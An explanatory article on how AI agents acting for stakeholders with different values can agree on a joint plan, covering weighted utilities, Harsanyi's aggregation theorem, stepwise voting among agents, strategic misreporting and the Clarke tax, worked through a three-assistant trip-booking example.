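# How AI agents acting for people with different values can agree on a joint plan

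## Several agents, different values, one plan to agree on

Joint planning among agents with different values is a problem in multi-agent systems, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with several autonomous programs acting in one environment. An agent here is an AI system that chooses actions on behalf of a person or organisation, called its stakeholder. The problem arises when several agents have to carry out one plan together and their stakeholders do not care about the same things to the same degree. For example, one stakeholder may want a shared trip to be fast, while another wants it to be cheap.

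Computer scientists have worked on this problem since the 1980s, and many people now have software assistants worth delegating to. In *How I'm Using AI Agents*, Caplan (2026) reports that the agents he was testing researched and booked his train tickets during one week in October. Agents like these also encounter each other. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) describes different users' agents interacting over a shared codebase, calendar or budget, and notes that several people's agents can already add dishes to a single group cart on the delivery service DoorDash.

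### One trip, three assistants

Three colleagues have to travel together to a meeting. Each has an AI assistant, and the assistants, A, B and C, must book one shared trip by plane (F, for flight), train (T) or car (D, for driving).

A world state describes everything relevant to the plan at one moment. In the present state, nobody has a ticket or has spent any money. In three possible later states, the colleagues have arrived by air, rail or road. An action is something an agent can do to change the state, such as reserving seats or paying for them. A transition consists of the state before an action, the action itself, and the state after it. AI planning traditionally represents the world this way, and *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) builds its formal model of values on this representation.

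A joint plan is a sequence of actions that assigns every agent its part and leads from the present world state to a later one. For the train, A might hold three seats, B might enter the travellers' details and C might pay. The agents don't have to want the same thing to agree on a plan, because each can have its own reason for following it. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) gives the example of a husband and wife with one car and two workplaces. Alone, each would take the car. Together, they could agree that he drops her at her office and then drives on to his own, which means a detour for him. Each does this for private reasons, and if one dropped out, the other would carry on only if that still suited him or her.

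Each of the three ways of travelling leads to one outcome, so F, T and D can each stand for both a plan and the world state it ends in.

A value is a standard for judging one state of the world better than another. The three values that matter for the trip are speed, low emissions and low cost. Each option has a score out of 10 for each value, and higher is always better.

| | Speed | Low emissions | Low cost |
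|---|---|---|---|
| Flight (F) | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Train (T) | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Car (D) | 2 | 5 | 10 |

The train is the expensive option here, which will not surprise anyone who has booked one late.

The assistants differ in their value weighting, which is how much each value counts for the stakeholder. A puts a weight of 0.6 on speed, B on low emissions and C on low cost. Each puts 0.2 on each of the other two values, so every agent's weights add up to 1. An option's worth to an agent is the sum of the option's scores, each multiplied by the agent's weight on that value. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, calls this kind of weighted sum the canonical example of a utility function, a rule that turns outcomes into a single number.

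Writing *u*(A, F) for the worth that A gives to the flight, the calculation runs:

*u*(A, F) = 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 6 + 0 + 1 = 7.0

The other eight figures come out in the same way.

| | Flight (F) | Train (T) | Car (D) | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A (speed) | 7.0 | 6.8 | 4.2 | F, T, D |
| Agent B (emissions) | 3.0 | 7.6 | 5.4 | T, D, F |
| Agent C (cost) | 5.0 | 3.6 | 7.4 | D, F, T |

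Every option is one agent's first choice, another's second and the remaining agent's last, but the strength of these preferences varies a good deal. An agent's value-based preference is how much it prefers one world state to another with respect to a value or set of values. A prefers the flight to the train by only 0.2, while B prefers the train to the flight by 4.6. A procedure that uses only the agents' rankings does not account for this difference.

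The figures in a row can safely be compared because all three belong to one agent. Concluding from a column that the train does B more good than it does C assumes that a point of worth is the same amount of benefit for everybody. Zlotkin and Rosenschein make the simplifying assumption that the agents' designers have some way to convert every agent's utility into common units, but the table doesn't provide one.

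### Facts, scores and weights

A, B and C agree on the facts, including how long the flight takes, what it emits and what it costs, and they would all fill in the same table of scores. They rank the options in three different orders only because they weight the criteria differently.

A disagreement over facts would be different, because new information could resolve it. Suppose A learns that the airport has long security queues, so the flight deserves a 9 for speed, not a 10. The flight's worth for A drops from 7.0 to 6.4, which leaves the train highest in A's row at 6.8. A switches to the train, which should please its stakeholder. No such discovery would settle the disagreement between A and C, because C already knows that the car is slow and A already knows that it is cheap, though the colleagues might still persuade one another.

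Agents can disagree about what a value means, as well as about the facts and the weights. Two assistants could accept the same fuel figures but score a car differently because one counts emissions per vehicle and the other per traveller. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) separate the meaning of values from their weights. They use "grounding" for the way a group scores outcomes against each value, and "value system" for the preferences that follow once an agent has weighted those scores. They assume that people in one society, or in one profession such as medicine, nearly agree on the grounding. They expect the weights to differ widely, citing differences between countries in answers to the World Values Survey.

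That assumption is easier to accept for some values than for others. Speed can be measured with a clock and cost with a price list, but fairness has no such standard measure. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) note that it can mean a balance of give and take or an equal division of the work. The trip example is deliberately simple. In a real dispute, the parties may well believe they weight the values differently when they have in fact scored different things.

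The study of societies also defines a simple measure of how far apart two agents are, called discordance, which is the share of pairs of alternatives that they rank differently. The trip has three pairs of options. A and B agree that the train beats the car but disagree about the other two pairs, so their discordance is two thirds. It is also two thirds for A and C, and for B and C. When the assistants rank the options on any single value alone, the discordance between any two of them is zero.

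The effect of a weight also depends on the scale of the scores. In the study of individual agents, a driver chooses between a short route through a congested city centre and a slightly slower highway. The scores are costs in time and fuel, so closer to zero is better. The city route gets −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the highway gets −2.1 and −1.2. The driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, which makes the totals −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the highway. The driver takes the highway because the saving in fuel makes up for the lost time, even with time counted double.

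Counting time in units half as long doubles the efficiency figures to −3.6 and −4.2, and the same two-to-one weights then give −9.2 for the city and −9.6 for the highway. The choice flips to the city, although nothing about the roads or the driver has changed. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn about this dependence on units. A weight of 0.6 on speed has no meaning until somebody has fixed what a 10 for speed is, and A, B and C already agree on that scale too.

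Another limit of the weighted sum is that it always lets a good score on one value make up for a bad score on another, and some stakeholders do not think that way. If C's employer refused to reimburse anything that scored below 5 on cost, the train would be ruled out for C, however clean and fast it was, and no set of weights would properly express that refusal. Rădulescu and colleagues allow for utility functions with such thresholds. Leaving them out of the trip example keeps the arithmetic simple but probably makes the three colleagues more flexible than many real ones.

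### Why a shared goal would make this easier

If all three assistants worked for one travel department with A's weights, they would have nothing to negotiate. They would book the flight, which scores 7.0 against 6.8 and 4.2 for the other two options.

Planning for a common goal can still be very hard because there are so many combinations of actions to search. If each of three agents can do any of ten things at a given step, the group has a thousand combinations to consider, and each further agent multiplies the number by ten. The agents may also lack information or get in each other's way, but they have no reason to want different plans. Rădulescu and colleagues observe that one can, in principle, treat such a group as a single agent that picks everybody's actions.

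The survey contrasts this with a group of friends who each send an agent to help choose a holiday. The friends agree that cost, distance to the beach, hours of sun and nearby museums are relevant, and they will all get the same holiday. According to the survey, the decision may be hard only because they value that holiday differently.

The three colleagues are in the same position as those friends. In another of the survey's examples, people can also get different outcomes. Two commuters each choose between a taxi (cost 20, time 10) and a train (cost 5, time 30), and they split the fare if both take the taxi. If their priorities differ, they can sometimes travel separately, one by taxi and the other by train. The colleagues don't have that option because all three must board the same vehicle.

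Zlotkin and Rosenschein made much the same distinction in their own field in the 1990s. Some researchers used "negotiation" to mean how a system assigns tasks in pursuit of one overall utility, while others used it for dealings between agents that represent truly distinct parties and are designed without regard to any overall utility. More recently, Paliskara and colleagues note that evaluations of agent teams have mostly involved agents with a shared goal, and they count only a few studies that give each party its own agent.

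### Four views, and where they part

The table of worths has one row for each of the three agents. A group preference would add a fourth row, a single ranking or scoring of the world states attributed to the group as a whole. An aggregation rule is a procedure that takes the members' preferences and produces either a group preference or a group choice directly. The four main views on how the agents should proceed differ first in how they regard the group preference.

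- Settle the group preference, then plan. Sierra and colleagues call the determination of a group's joint preferences "key to enable their joint planning", so the assistants would fill in the fourth row and head for the state that scores best in it.
- Vote as the plan grows. On this view, which goes back to *Multi-Agent Planning as a Dynamic Search for Social Consensus* (1993), the agents build the plan one step at a time and vote on what the group should do next.
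- Bargain over whole plans. Zlotkin and Rosenschein have each agent compare a proposed joint plan with what it could achieve on its own, and accept only a deal that leaves it no worse off.
- Agree on rules of conduct. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, have every robot keep to the right of the path, which prevents head-on collisions without an arbiter or a negotiation, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) extends the thought to people with divergent values, who would negotiate standards for the role that an AI system fills.

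The most basic dispute is whether the fourth row is needed. The husband and wife get to work without having a ranking as a couple. But three colleagues with three different favourites must end up in one vehicle, and any procedure for choosing it could look like a group preference under another name.

If the agents do want a fourth row, they have to decide how to combine a 0.6 on speed with a 0.6 on cost, and whether A's 7.0 and C's 7.4 are on the same scale. The group ranking may also change during the booking, which takes several steps. It could put the train first when A reserves the seats, but the car first by the time C has to pay.

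The three users may not need three separate assistants. A single agent that received all three requests could do the calculations without exchanging messages or persuading anyone. Paliskara and colleagues have compared this arrangement with teams in which each user has a separate agent. A single agent would still need a way to choose between the flight, the train and the car.

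## First view: settle one group preference, then plan from it

If A, B and C settled their disagreements before planning by filling in the fourth row of the table, they would have one agreed score for every world state. They could then use any planning method built for a single agent to find the sequence of actions that leads to the best state, just as they would if they all worked for the same travel department.

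### From single preferences to a group preference

Sierra and colleagues model this view formally. Their model starts with a labelled transition system, made up of the world states, actions and transitions introduced earlier. A path is a chain of transitions, each beginning where the last one ended, so carrying out a joint plan means following a path.

They then define a preference function that takes two states, an agent and a value, and returns a number from −1 to 1 for the agent's preference between the states based on that value. A positive number means the agent prefers the second state, and zero means it is indifferent.

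The trip's scores run from 0 to 10, so dividing a difference in scores by 10 keeps it between −1 and 1. Switching from the flight to the train gives (8 − 10)/10 = −0.2 for speed, +1.0 for low emissions and −0.5 for low cost. These figures are the same for every agent because the agents share one table of scores.

A group needs a preference that covers all its agents and all their values together. Sierra and colleagues define four aggregation functions for getting there:

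- *p* combines one agent's preferences on several values into that agent's overall preference.
- *f* combines those overall preferences across the agents.
- *q* combines the agents' preferences on one value into a group preference on that value.
- *g* combines those group preferences across the values.

We can therefore reach a group preference over everything in two ways, by applying *p* then *f* or *q* then *g*. Both give the same result if all four functions are plain averages, but in general the order can matter.

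For the trip, *p* can be the weighted sum that the assistants already use. A's preference for the train over the flight is 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.02. B's is +0.46 and C's is −0.14. If *f* is a plain average, the group's preference is +0.10. A and C mildly prefer to fly, but B's strong preference for the train outweighs theirs.

The other route also gives +0.10 in this example. All three agents have the same figure for each value, so *q* has no effect, and the result is the average of −0.2, +1.0 and −0.5. The two routes agree because the example is symmetrical, with the three agents' weights on each value adding up to 1.

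### Scoring a plan or a rule

A path's score is the average preference change per transition. Sierra and colleagues mostly apply this to norms, which are rules that change what an action leads to. For example, under a 20% income tax, receiving a salary leads to a state with less money than it would without the tax. To score a norm, they add up the preference changes across every path possible under it and divide by the total number of transitions.

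Averaging over steps can mislead agents when they choose between plans of different lengths. If each preference is the difference between two states' scores, as in the trip, the intermediate scores cancel out and the total depends only on where the plan starts and ends. The average also depends on the number of steps. A total gain of 0.3 averages 0.10 over three steps but only 0.05 over six, so a longer booking process would look worse even if it led to the same train. The total is probably a better guide for comparing such plans.

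The worked example in Sierra and colleagues' paper is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with taxes. In each round, two agents choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 6 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 9 and the other gets nothing. The options are no tax, a flat tax of one third, and a graduated tax of 0, 3 and 5 on gains of 3, 6 and 9 respectively. The value in question is equality, which the researchers define in four ways. The strictest definition measures only the gap between the two agents' accumulated gains, and the loosest amounts to personal gain.

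They sampled 20,000 ten-round games for each setting. On the strict definition, the graduated tax scored best whenever one agent always made the same move and the other chose at random. That makes sense, since this tax shrinks the gap between a lone defector and its victim from 9 to 4. On the loosest definition, neither tax ever scored higher than no tax. When both agents moved at random, no norm scored higher than the others on any definition.

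All of these scores belong to one of the two agents, so the example never combines the preferences of both.

Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, restate the model as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of step-by-step decisions. They do choose an aggregation function, a plain average over values or over agents. They also average within each path first, then across paths. Suppose one path has a single step that scores −0.6 and another has three steps that each score 0. Sierra and colleagues' formula averages over all four steps, giving −0.6/4 = −0.15. Barez and Torr's gives (−0.6 + 0)/2 = −0.3, because it weights the two paths equally despite their different lengths. The two formulas agree if all the paths have the same length.

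Their example is a self-driving car that can be safe, unsafe or in an accident. Under the norm "always drive slow", the car stays safe, so nothing changes and the norm scores 0 for safety. Under "drive fast when safe", it can go from safe to unsafe (−0.2) and then to an accident (−0.4), and the average over the four possible paths is about −0.22. The slow norm correctly scores higher, but the measure only counts changes, so a rule that left a car permanently unsafe would also score 0.

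Barez and Torr acknowledge that their version treats the result of each action as certain, although real environments are often unpredictable. They also acknowledge that it leaves out how confident people are in their preferences and how values change over time, and that nobody had tested it on real data. They add that the choice between, say, a utilitarian and an egalitarian way of combining preferences can "profoundly influence" the result.

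### Which aggregation function?

Sierra and colleagues leave that choice to future work, but they pose the formal question of which function gives the group the highest alignment score. Without some other limit on the candidates, the answer is trivial, because a function that returned +1 for every transition would always score highest.

The follow-up work did not settle the matter either. Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, summarise the model but do not use the aggregation functions. Instead, they look for sets of strategies in which no agent could improve its own alignment by changing only its own strategy. This view depends most on the step from three rows to a fourth, which is also the least developed part of the model.

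People who hold this view usually rely on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which criticizes aggregating preferences in AI alignment, describes the theorem as the usual technical justification for doing so.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns choices between gambles, and it uses gambles to measure how much an agent wants something. Agent A prefers the flight to the train and the train to the car. If A's utility is 1 for the flight and 0 for the car, the train's utility is the probability p at which A would be indifferent between the train for certain and a gamble that gives the flight with probability p and the car otherwise. A's worths of 7.0, 6.8 and 4.2 can serve as utilities only if p is (6.8 − 4.2)/(7.0 − 4.2), or about 93%.

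An agent can be measured in this way if its preferences between gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Roughly, the agent can compare any two gambles, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Mixing the same third possibility into both gambles doesn't change which it prefers, and no outcome is so good or bad that its probability stops mattering.

Harsanyi's theorem has three premises:

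1. Each member's preferences between gambles satisfy these axioms.
2. The group's preferences between gambles satisfy them too.
3. If every member finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the group. If some member also finds it strictly better, the group does as well.

It follows that the group's utility for any outcome is a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

*U*(group) = *w*₁ × *u*₁ + *w*₂ × *u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ × *u*ₙ

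Harsanyi's own version of the third premise was weaker. It required only that the group be indifferent whenever every member is, which still yields a weighted sum but allows negative weights.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) uses an example to explain why the answer has to be a sum. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. The example compares two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, while tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

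Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both tosses, so she is indifferent between them. Bob is indifferent for the same reason, and by the third premise the group must be too. Let the group's utility be 0 when both get coconuts. The two tosses then have equal expected utility only if

*U*(apple, strawberry) = *U*(apple, coconut) + *U*(coconut, strawberry)

The first term on the right depends only on what Ann gets, and the second only on what Bob gets. When Bob's coconut is fixed, the group must rank Ann's prospects as she does, so her term is her own utility multiplied by a constant, which is her weight. The same argument gives Bob's weight.

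The coin tosses also raise an objection to the third premise. In the first, Ann and Bob are lucky or unlucky together, while in the second, one of them always does better. Somebody who cares about equality for its own sake could reasonably prefer the first, even though neither Ann nor Bob does. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves includes this among the principled reasons for rejecting the premise. The second premise is also open to dispute, because it assumes that the group has preferences between gambles at all.

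The proof with fruit assumes we can give Ann and Bob any combination of outcomes, but on the trip A can't fly while B takes the train. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note, Harsanyi's original theorem still holds without this assumption, but the weights are no longer unique.

Much of the philosophical argument has been about whether a sum of these utilities is also a sum of well-being. Greaves considers that dispute largely semantic. It matters a good deal to anyone defending utilitarianism as a moral theory, but much less to three booking assistants, which need a consistent ranking but not a theory of well-being.

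The theorem is attractive for joint planning because its conclusion is hard to avoid. A group that is consistent about risk and never overrides a unanimous preference already behaves as if it were maximising some weighted sum of its members' utilities, whether or not anybody has written down the weights. On this view, it is better to choose the weights openly. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) derives the same weighted sum for AI systems that serve several people, provided that those people hold the same beliefs about what will happen.

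### The trip with equal weights

The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because an impartial judge would choose as if equally likely to be any member of the group. Equal weights are debatable for A, B and C, but they make the arithmetic easy.

| | A | B | C | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train (T) | 6.8 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 18.0 |
| Car (D) | 4.2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 17.0 |
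| Flight (F) | 7.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 |

The train wins, and the agents can start booking, although C will be paying for its own last choice.

Now suppose the trains stop running before C has paid. If the agents had agreed only on taking the train, they would have to start again, with A pressing for the flight and B and C preferring the car. With the group ranking, they already know to take the car, which comes next with 17 points. They don't need to exchange messages, because each agent can see this in the same row. That is useful when agents act at different times and something goes wrong while one is out of contact.

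*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the general reason. Under Harsanyi's premises, each member's weight is the same "regardless of state and policy", so a group that has settled the weights once can apply them to situations it had not discussed.

This works best if the group preference is a rule for scoring states rather than a list of options already considered. Suppose the railway provides a replacement coach that scores 3 for speed, 8 for low emissions and 5 for low cost. With this example's weights, the group total is the sum of the three scores, so the coach gets 16. That puts it between the car and the flight, so the agents still take the car.

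The event that stops the trains may also affect the other options. If stranded passengers filled the roads and the car's speed score dropped from 2 to 0, the car's total would fall to 15, the same as the flight's. The assistants would have to recalculate the totals and break the tie, but they would not have to decide again how much each person's priorities count.

### Too many states to score

The trip has three outcomes, but realistic problems have far more. If three agents choose among a thousand combinations of actions at every step, there are 10³⁰ possible paths over ten steps. No group could score them all in advance, and Barez and Torr accept that listing every path is infeasible in a large state space.

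Sierra and colleagues use Monte Carlo sampling, scoring a random selection of fixed-length paths and averaging the results. In their prisoner's dilemma, each round has four possible outcomes when both agents are free to choose, so ten rounds allow 4¹⁰ paths, a little over a million. Their sample of 20,000 is only about 2% of these, but it is enough for a good estimate because the precision of an average depends mainly on the sample size and the spread of the scores, and hardly at all on how many paths exist.

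Sampling works better for evaluating rules than for finding plans, however. A rule's score is an average over paths, which a random sample can estimate. A planner has to find the best path, and a random sample of 20,000 paths out of 10³⁰ is very unlikely to contain it. The planner therefore needs a way to score whatever states its search reaches.

The scores can be learned from examples. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) object that earlier methods required people to rate every possible decision against every value, and they use simple choices instead. In a Swiss dataset, 388 people had each chosen between two train routes nine times. The researchers used these choices, along with comparisons of the routes on time, cost and comfort, to train neural networks that could score any route from its travel time, price,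 number of changes and interval between trains.

A single set of weights for all travellers matched 80.7% of the choices on average, and three sets, for three groups, matched 84.5%. One ranking did nearly as well as three, but this may overstate how well a shared group preference fits. The single set put almost all its weight on comfort, and the researchers had left comfort undefined in the 28% of cases where one route had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains. They suspect that the model filled in these cases to fit the choices. If so, some of the 80.7% comes from counting whichever route people chose as the more comfortable one.

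A learned score can also match people's comparisons well and still be a poor basis for planning. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues found this in later work on simulated firefighters, who weighed professional practice against saving lives at all costs in a burning building. Scores learned once, from a fixed set of comparisons, agreed with 91.5% of the held-out preferences. Yet the plans based on them were useless, with a worst-case loss of about 45 points against the best available. The researchers then had the algorithm keep asking the simulated firefighters about new courses of action it was trying. Agreement rose only to 96.8%, but the worst-case loss fell to about 0.1. Agents that plan from a learned group preference should therefore test it on the plans it recommends, as well as on the examples it was learned from.

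Learning a group preference from data still requires choosing an aggregation rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) examines the reward models that developers use to train language models. A reward model is a scoring function fitted to many people's choices between pairs of answers. When those people disagree, fitting one scoring function to all their choices amounts to aggregating their preferences. Under ideal conditions, the standard method ranks answers by their Borda score, the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the answer to a randomly chosen alternative.

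This would not work for the trip. Each option comes first, second and last once, so all three have a Borda score of one half. A reward model trained on the assistants' pairwise choices would rate the flight, the train and the car equally. The equal-weight sum separates them only because it also uses the strength of each preference.

Halpern and colleagues also warn that near-duplicates among the options can change the learned scores. Suppose the comparisons include a second flight, an hour later but otherwise identical, and the agents are indifferent between the two. Two of the three agents prefer the car to either flight, and two of the three prefer either flight to the train, so adding the second flight raises the car's score and lowers the train's. Against a randomly chosen alternative, the car now wins 56% of the time, each flight 50% and the train 44%. The car comes first and the train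 last, although no agent's preferences have changed. A, B and C could avoid this by sharing their worths, but developers who train reward models typically have only the comparisons.

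## Second view: vote on the plan one step at a time

A group that settles all its preferences before planning has to score many world states it will never come near. In the early 1990s, the computer scientists Eithan Ephrati and Jeffrey Rosenschein proposed voting during planning instead. In *Multi-Agent Planning as a Dynamic Search for Social Consensus*, the agents vote at each step on only the states they could move to next, and the group's preference emerges gradually from these votes.

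### How the agents build the plan

Each agent starts with a private goal. The agents then repeat the following steps:

1. Each agent names some conditions, or constraints, that it wants the next state to meet. It can keep the rest of its goal to itself.
2. The group combines these constraints into candidate next states, each meeting as many of them as can hold together.
3. Every agent votes by giving each candidate a worth.
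4. The group adds up the votes, discards the poor candidates and extends the plan.
5. The search stops when no extension would raise social welfare, which here means the sum of the agents' worths.

*The Clarke Tax as a Consensus Mechanism Among Automated Agents* (Ephrati and Rosenschein, 1991) gives a numerical example set in a blocks world, a standard test problem in which agents stack blocks by moving one block at a time. The paper's agents vote once over a list of candidates, but the same numbers can illustrate one round of the stepwise search.

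There are four blocks (W, G, R and B), four numbered slots and three agents:

- Agent 1 wants G in slot 3 and W in slot 2.
- Agent 2 wants W on G and R on W.
- Agent 3 wants W in slot 3 and B on W.

They can't all succeed, because W can't be in two slots and only one block fits on top of it. But putting G in slot 3 and W on top of G meets one of each agent's two conditions. The agents then have to decide what to put on W.

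From the starting position, the agents' goals are 2, 3 and 4 moves away, and each agent values its goal at that number of points. A state's worth to an agent is the value of its goal minus the moves it would still need. The three best candidates all have W on G in slot 3:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R on W | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Nothing on W | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| B on W | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

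Leaving W bare wins. It completes nobody's goal, but it leaves every agent one move away from its goal. In the next round, adding R or B would lower the total to 5, and moving W to slot 2 for Agent 1 would bring it to 5 at most, so the search stops. If somebody's goal has to be completed, Ephrati and Rosenschein (1991) suggest tossing a coin to decide whose.

The group can also discard a candidate before voting if another would leave every agent at least as close to its goal and at least one agent closer.

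The result depends heavily on how the agents score a half-finished state. If they gave points only for a completed goal, the bare W would get nothing, and B on W would win with Agent 3's 4 points. Likewise, once C has paid for the tickets for the trip, the travellers have less money and are no closer to their meeting, so assistants that scored only the immediate state would never buy anything. They have to score a state by the outcomes it can lead to.

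For A, B and C, the first vote decides almost the whole plan. Holding train seats, holding plane seats and reserving a car lead to three different trips, so each assistant would score each option by the worth it gives the resulting trip. The train would win with 18 points, as in the group ranking. A simple majority vote wouldn't produce a winner, because each option would lose to one of the others by two votes to one.

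### What the group gains, and what is still hard

*Multi-agent planning as search for a consensus that maximizes social welfare* (1994) presents an earlier version of the procedure and lists two advantages. The agents don't have to reveal their preferences in full, and nobody has to list final states before the vote. The stepwise method also allows agents' priorities to change during planning. If C's employer cut the travel budget after A had held the seats, C could vote differently at the next step.

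The gain in privacy is sometimes small. A, B and C share one table of scores, so anyone who sees A vote 7.0 for the flight and 6.8 for the train can work out A's exact weights, because only one set of weights that adds up to 1 fits both figures. An agent with a more complicated goal would reveal less with each vote, though an observer could still learn a lot over a long plan.

Ephrati and Rosenschein acknowledge that merging temporary constraints is difficult. An agent may need a slot to stay empty for just two moves, or seats to stay on hold until it has entered the passengers' names. The group then has to work out which conditions can hold together and when each can lapse. Six conditions have 64 subsets, and thirty have more than a billion. The agents don't have to list every final state, but they still do part of that work when they combine their constraints.

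### Why an agent would misreport

So far the agents have voted honestly, and C has ended up with its last choice. C could do better by lying. If it reported that the car was worth 10 to it instead of 7.4, the car's total would rise to 19.6 and beat the train's 18. The chosen option's true worth to C would then rise from 3.6 to 7.4.

The others can do this too. If each assistant reported 10 for its favourite and 0 for everything else, all three options would get 10 points and the group would learn nothing from the vote. The group also can't assume that the agents will be honest. Ephrati and Rosenschein (1996) point out in *Deriving consensus in multiagent systems* that the designers of a shared environment set its rules, but each builder can design an agent however they like.

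Asking for rankings instead of numbers doesn't remove the problem. Suppose each assistant names one option and the flight wins any tie. Honest votes give each option one vote, so the flight, B's last choice, wins. If B names the car instead of the train, the car wins with two votes and B gets its second choice.

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, shows that this is a general problem. As *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) states it, the theorem covers every voting rule that leaves nothing to chance, doesn't simply follow one voter (a "dictator"), and chooses among at least three alternatives, any of which can win. Under every such rule, a voter can get a better result in at least one situation by misreporting their preferences. The theorem doesn't imply that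 voters can always gain this way, or that they will notice when they can.

### The Clarke tax

The theorem assumes that voters may rank the outcomes in any order. Payments offer a way around the theorem because they rule out some rankings. Each outcome then consists of a plan and a payment, and everybody prefers to pay less for the same plan.

Charging each agent what it bid would create a different problem, free-riding. If A expected the train to win anyway, it could report a low worth for the train and let the others pay. If enough agents do this and misjudge what will win, the group ends up with a worse plan.

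In 1971 the economist E. H. Clarke published a solution that charges an agent only for the difference its vote makes to the others:

tax on an agent = the best total the others could have had without it − the total they get from the chosen plan

To find each assistant's tax, the group repeats the count without that assistant.

| Votes counted | Flight | Train | Car | Winner | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
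| All three | 15.0 | 18.0 | 17.0 | Train | |
| Without A | 8.0 | 11.2 | 12.8 | Car | A pays 12.8 − 11.2 = 1.6 |
| Without B | 12.0 | 10.4 | 11.6 | Flight | B pays 12.0 − 10.4 = 1.6 |
| Without C | 10.0 | 14.4 | 9.6 | Train | C pays nothing |

C no longer gains by lying. If it reports 10 for the car, the car still wins, but the others get only 9.6 instead of the 14.4 they would have had from the train. C owes the difference of 4.8, which leaves it with 7.4 − 4.8 = 2.6, less than the 3.6 it would have had by voting honestly.

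Understating doesn't help either. If A reported 6.0 for the train instead of 6.8, the train would still win and A would still owe 1.6, because A's own report isn't used to calculate its tax. If A reported 5.0, the car would win and A would owe nothing, but it would be left with 4.2, less than the 6.8 − 1.6 = 5.2 it gets by reporting honestly.

This works in general because of what an agent has left after tax:

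own worth for the chosen plan + the others' total for that plan − the best total the others could have had without it

The last term doesn't depend on the agent's vote, and the rest add up to the group's total. An agent that wants the most for itself therefore wants the plan with the highest true total, and it gets that plan by reporting its own worths truthfully. This holds whatever the other agents report.

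In the stepwise version, the agents vote at every step, but the group levies the tax only at the end. If it taxed every step, A might pay 1.6 when the group holds the seats, again when it enters the names and again when it buys the tickets, all for the same influence on the trip.

The final calculation undoes some of the advantages of voting step by step. To work out what A owes, the group has to know that B and C would have taken the car without A, which means finding out what B and C think of a plan the group never followed. With three agents, this can require three more searches. Another of the pair's papers, *Distributed consensus mechanisms for self-interested heterogeneous agents*, acknowledges that the tax leaves the agents no privacy about their preferences and requires a central agent to count the votes.

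### What the tax requires

The tax only makes sense if the agents can pay it in something they all value alike. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) states the guarantee for agents whose utilities can be expressed in money. (VCG stands for Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, the economists behind this family of rules.) A's 1.6 points would have to be converted into money, and the conversion can change the result. If C's employer were willing to pay twice as much per point as the others, C's votes would count double, and the car would beat the train by 24.4 to 21.6.

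Ephrati and Rosenschein suggest that agents could record debts and settle them later by doing work for others. This removes the need for an explicit common currency, but someone must keep the accounts and make agents do the work they owe. They ask, for instance, whether an agent could avoid its debts by repeatedly joining new voting groups.

The group also can't keep the tax. Suppose each assistant got back a third of the 3.2 points. C could then report 8.3 for the car. The train would still win, 18 to 17.9, but A would owe 2.5 and B would owe 2.1. C's share would rise from about 1.07 to 1.53 without any change in the trip.

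To prevent this, Ephrati and Rosenschein divide the society into voting groups and have taxed agents pay the tax to agents outside their own group. They group together agents whose goals involve the same objects, since those agents need to reach an agreement. Three colleagues booking a trip together would therefore need to find people outside their group to receive the tax.

The group loses that money. The train is worth 18 points, but after 3.2 points of tax the colleagues keep a total of only 14.8. This is less than they would have had from an untaxed flight, the worst of the three options. The result is not Pareto-efficient, because refunding a taxpayer would make that agent better off without hurting anyone else in the group. Ephrati and Rosenschein expect the waste to shrink in larger groups, where a single vote is less likely to change the outcome.

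Dividing the money or work the plan requires raises a similar issue. If whoever likes the train most pays most of the fare, everybody has a reason to appear less keen, even though that split may seem fair. The group therefore has to fix each agent's share before the vote.

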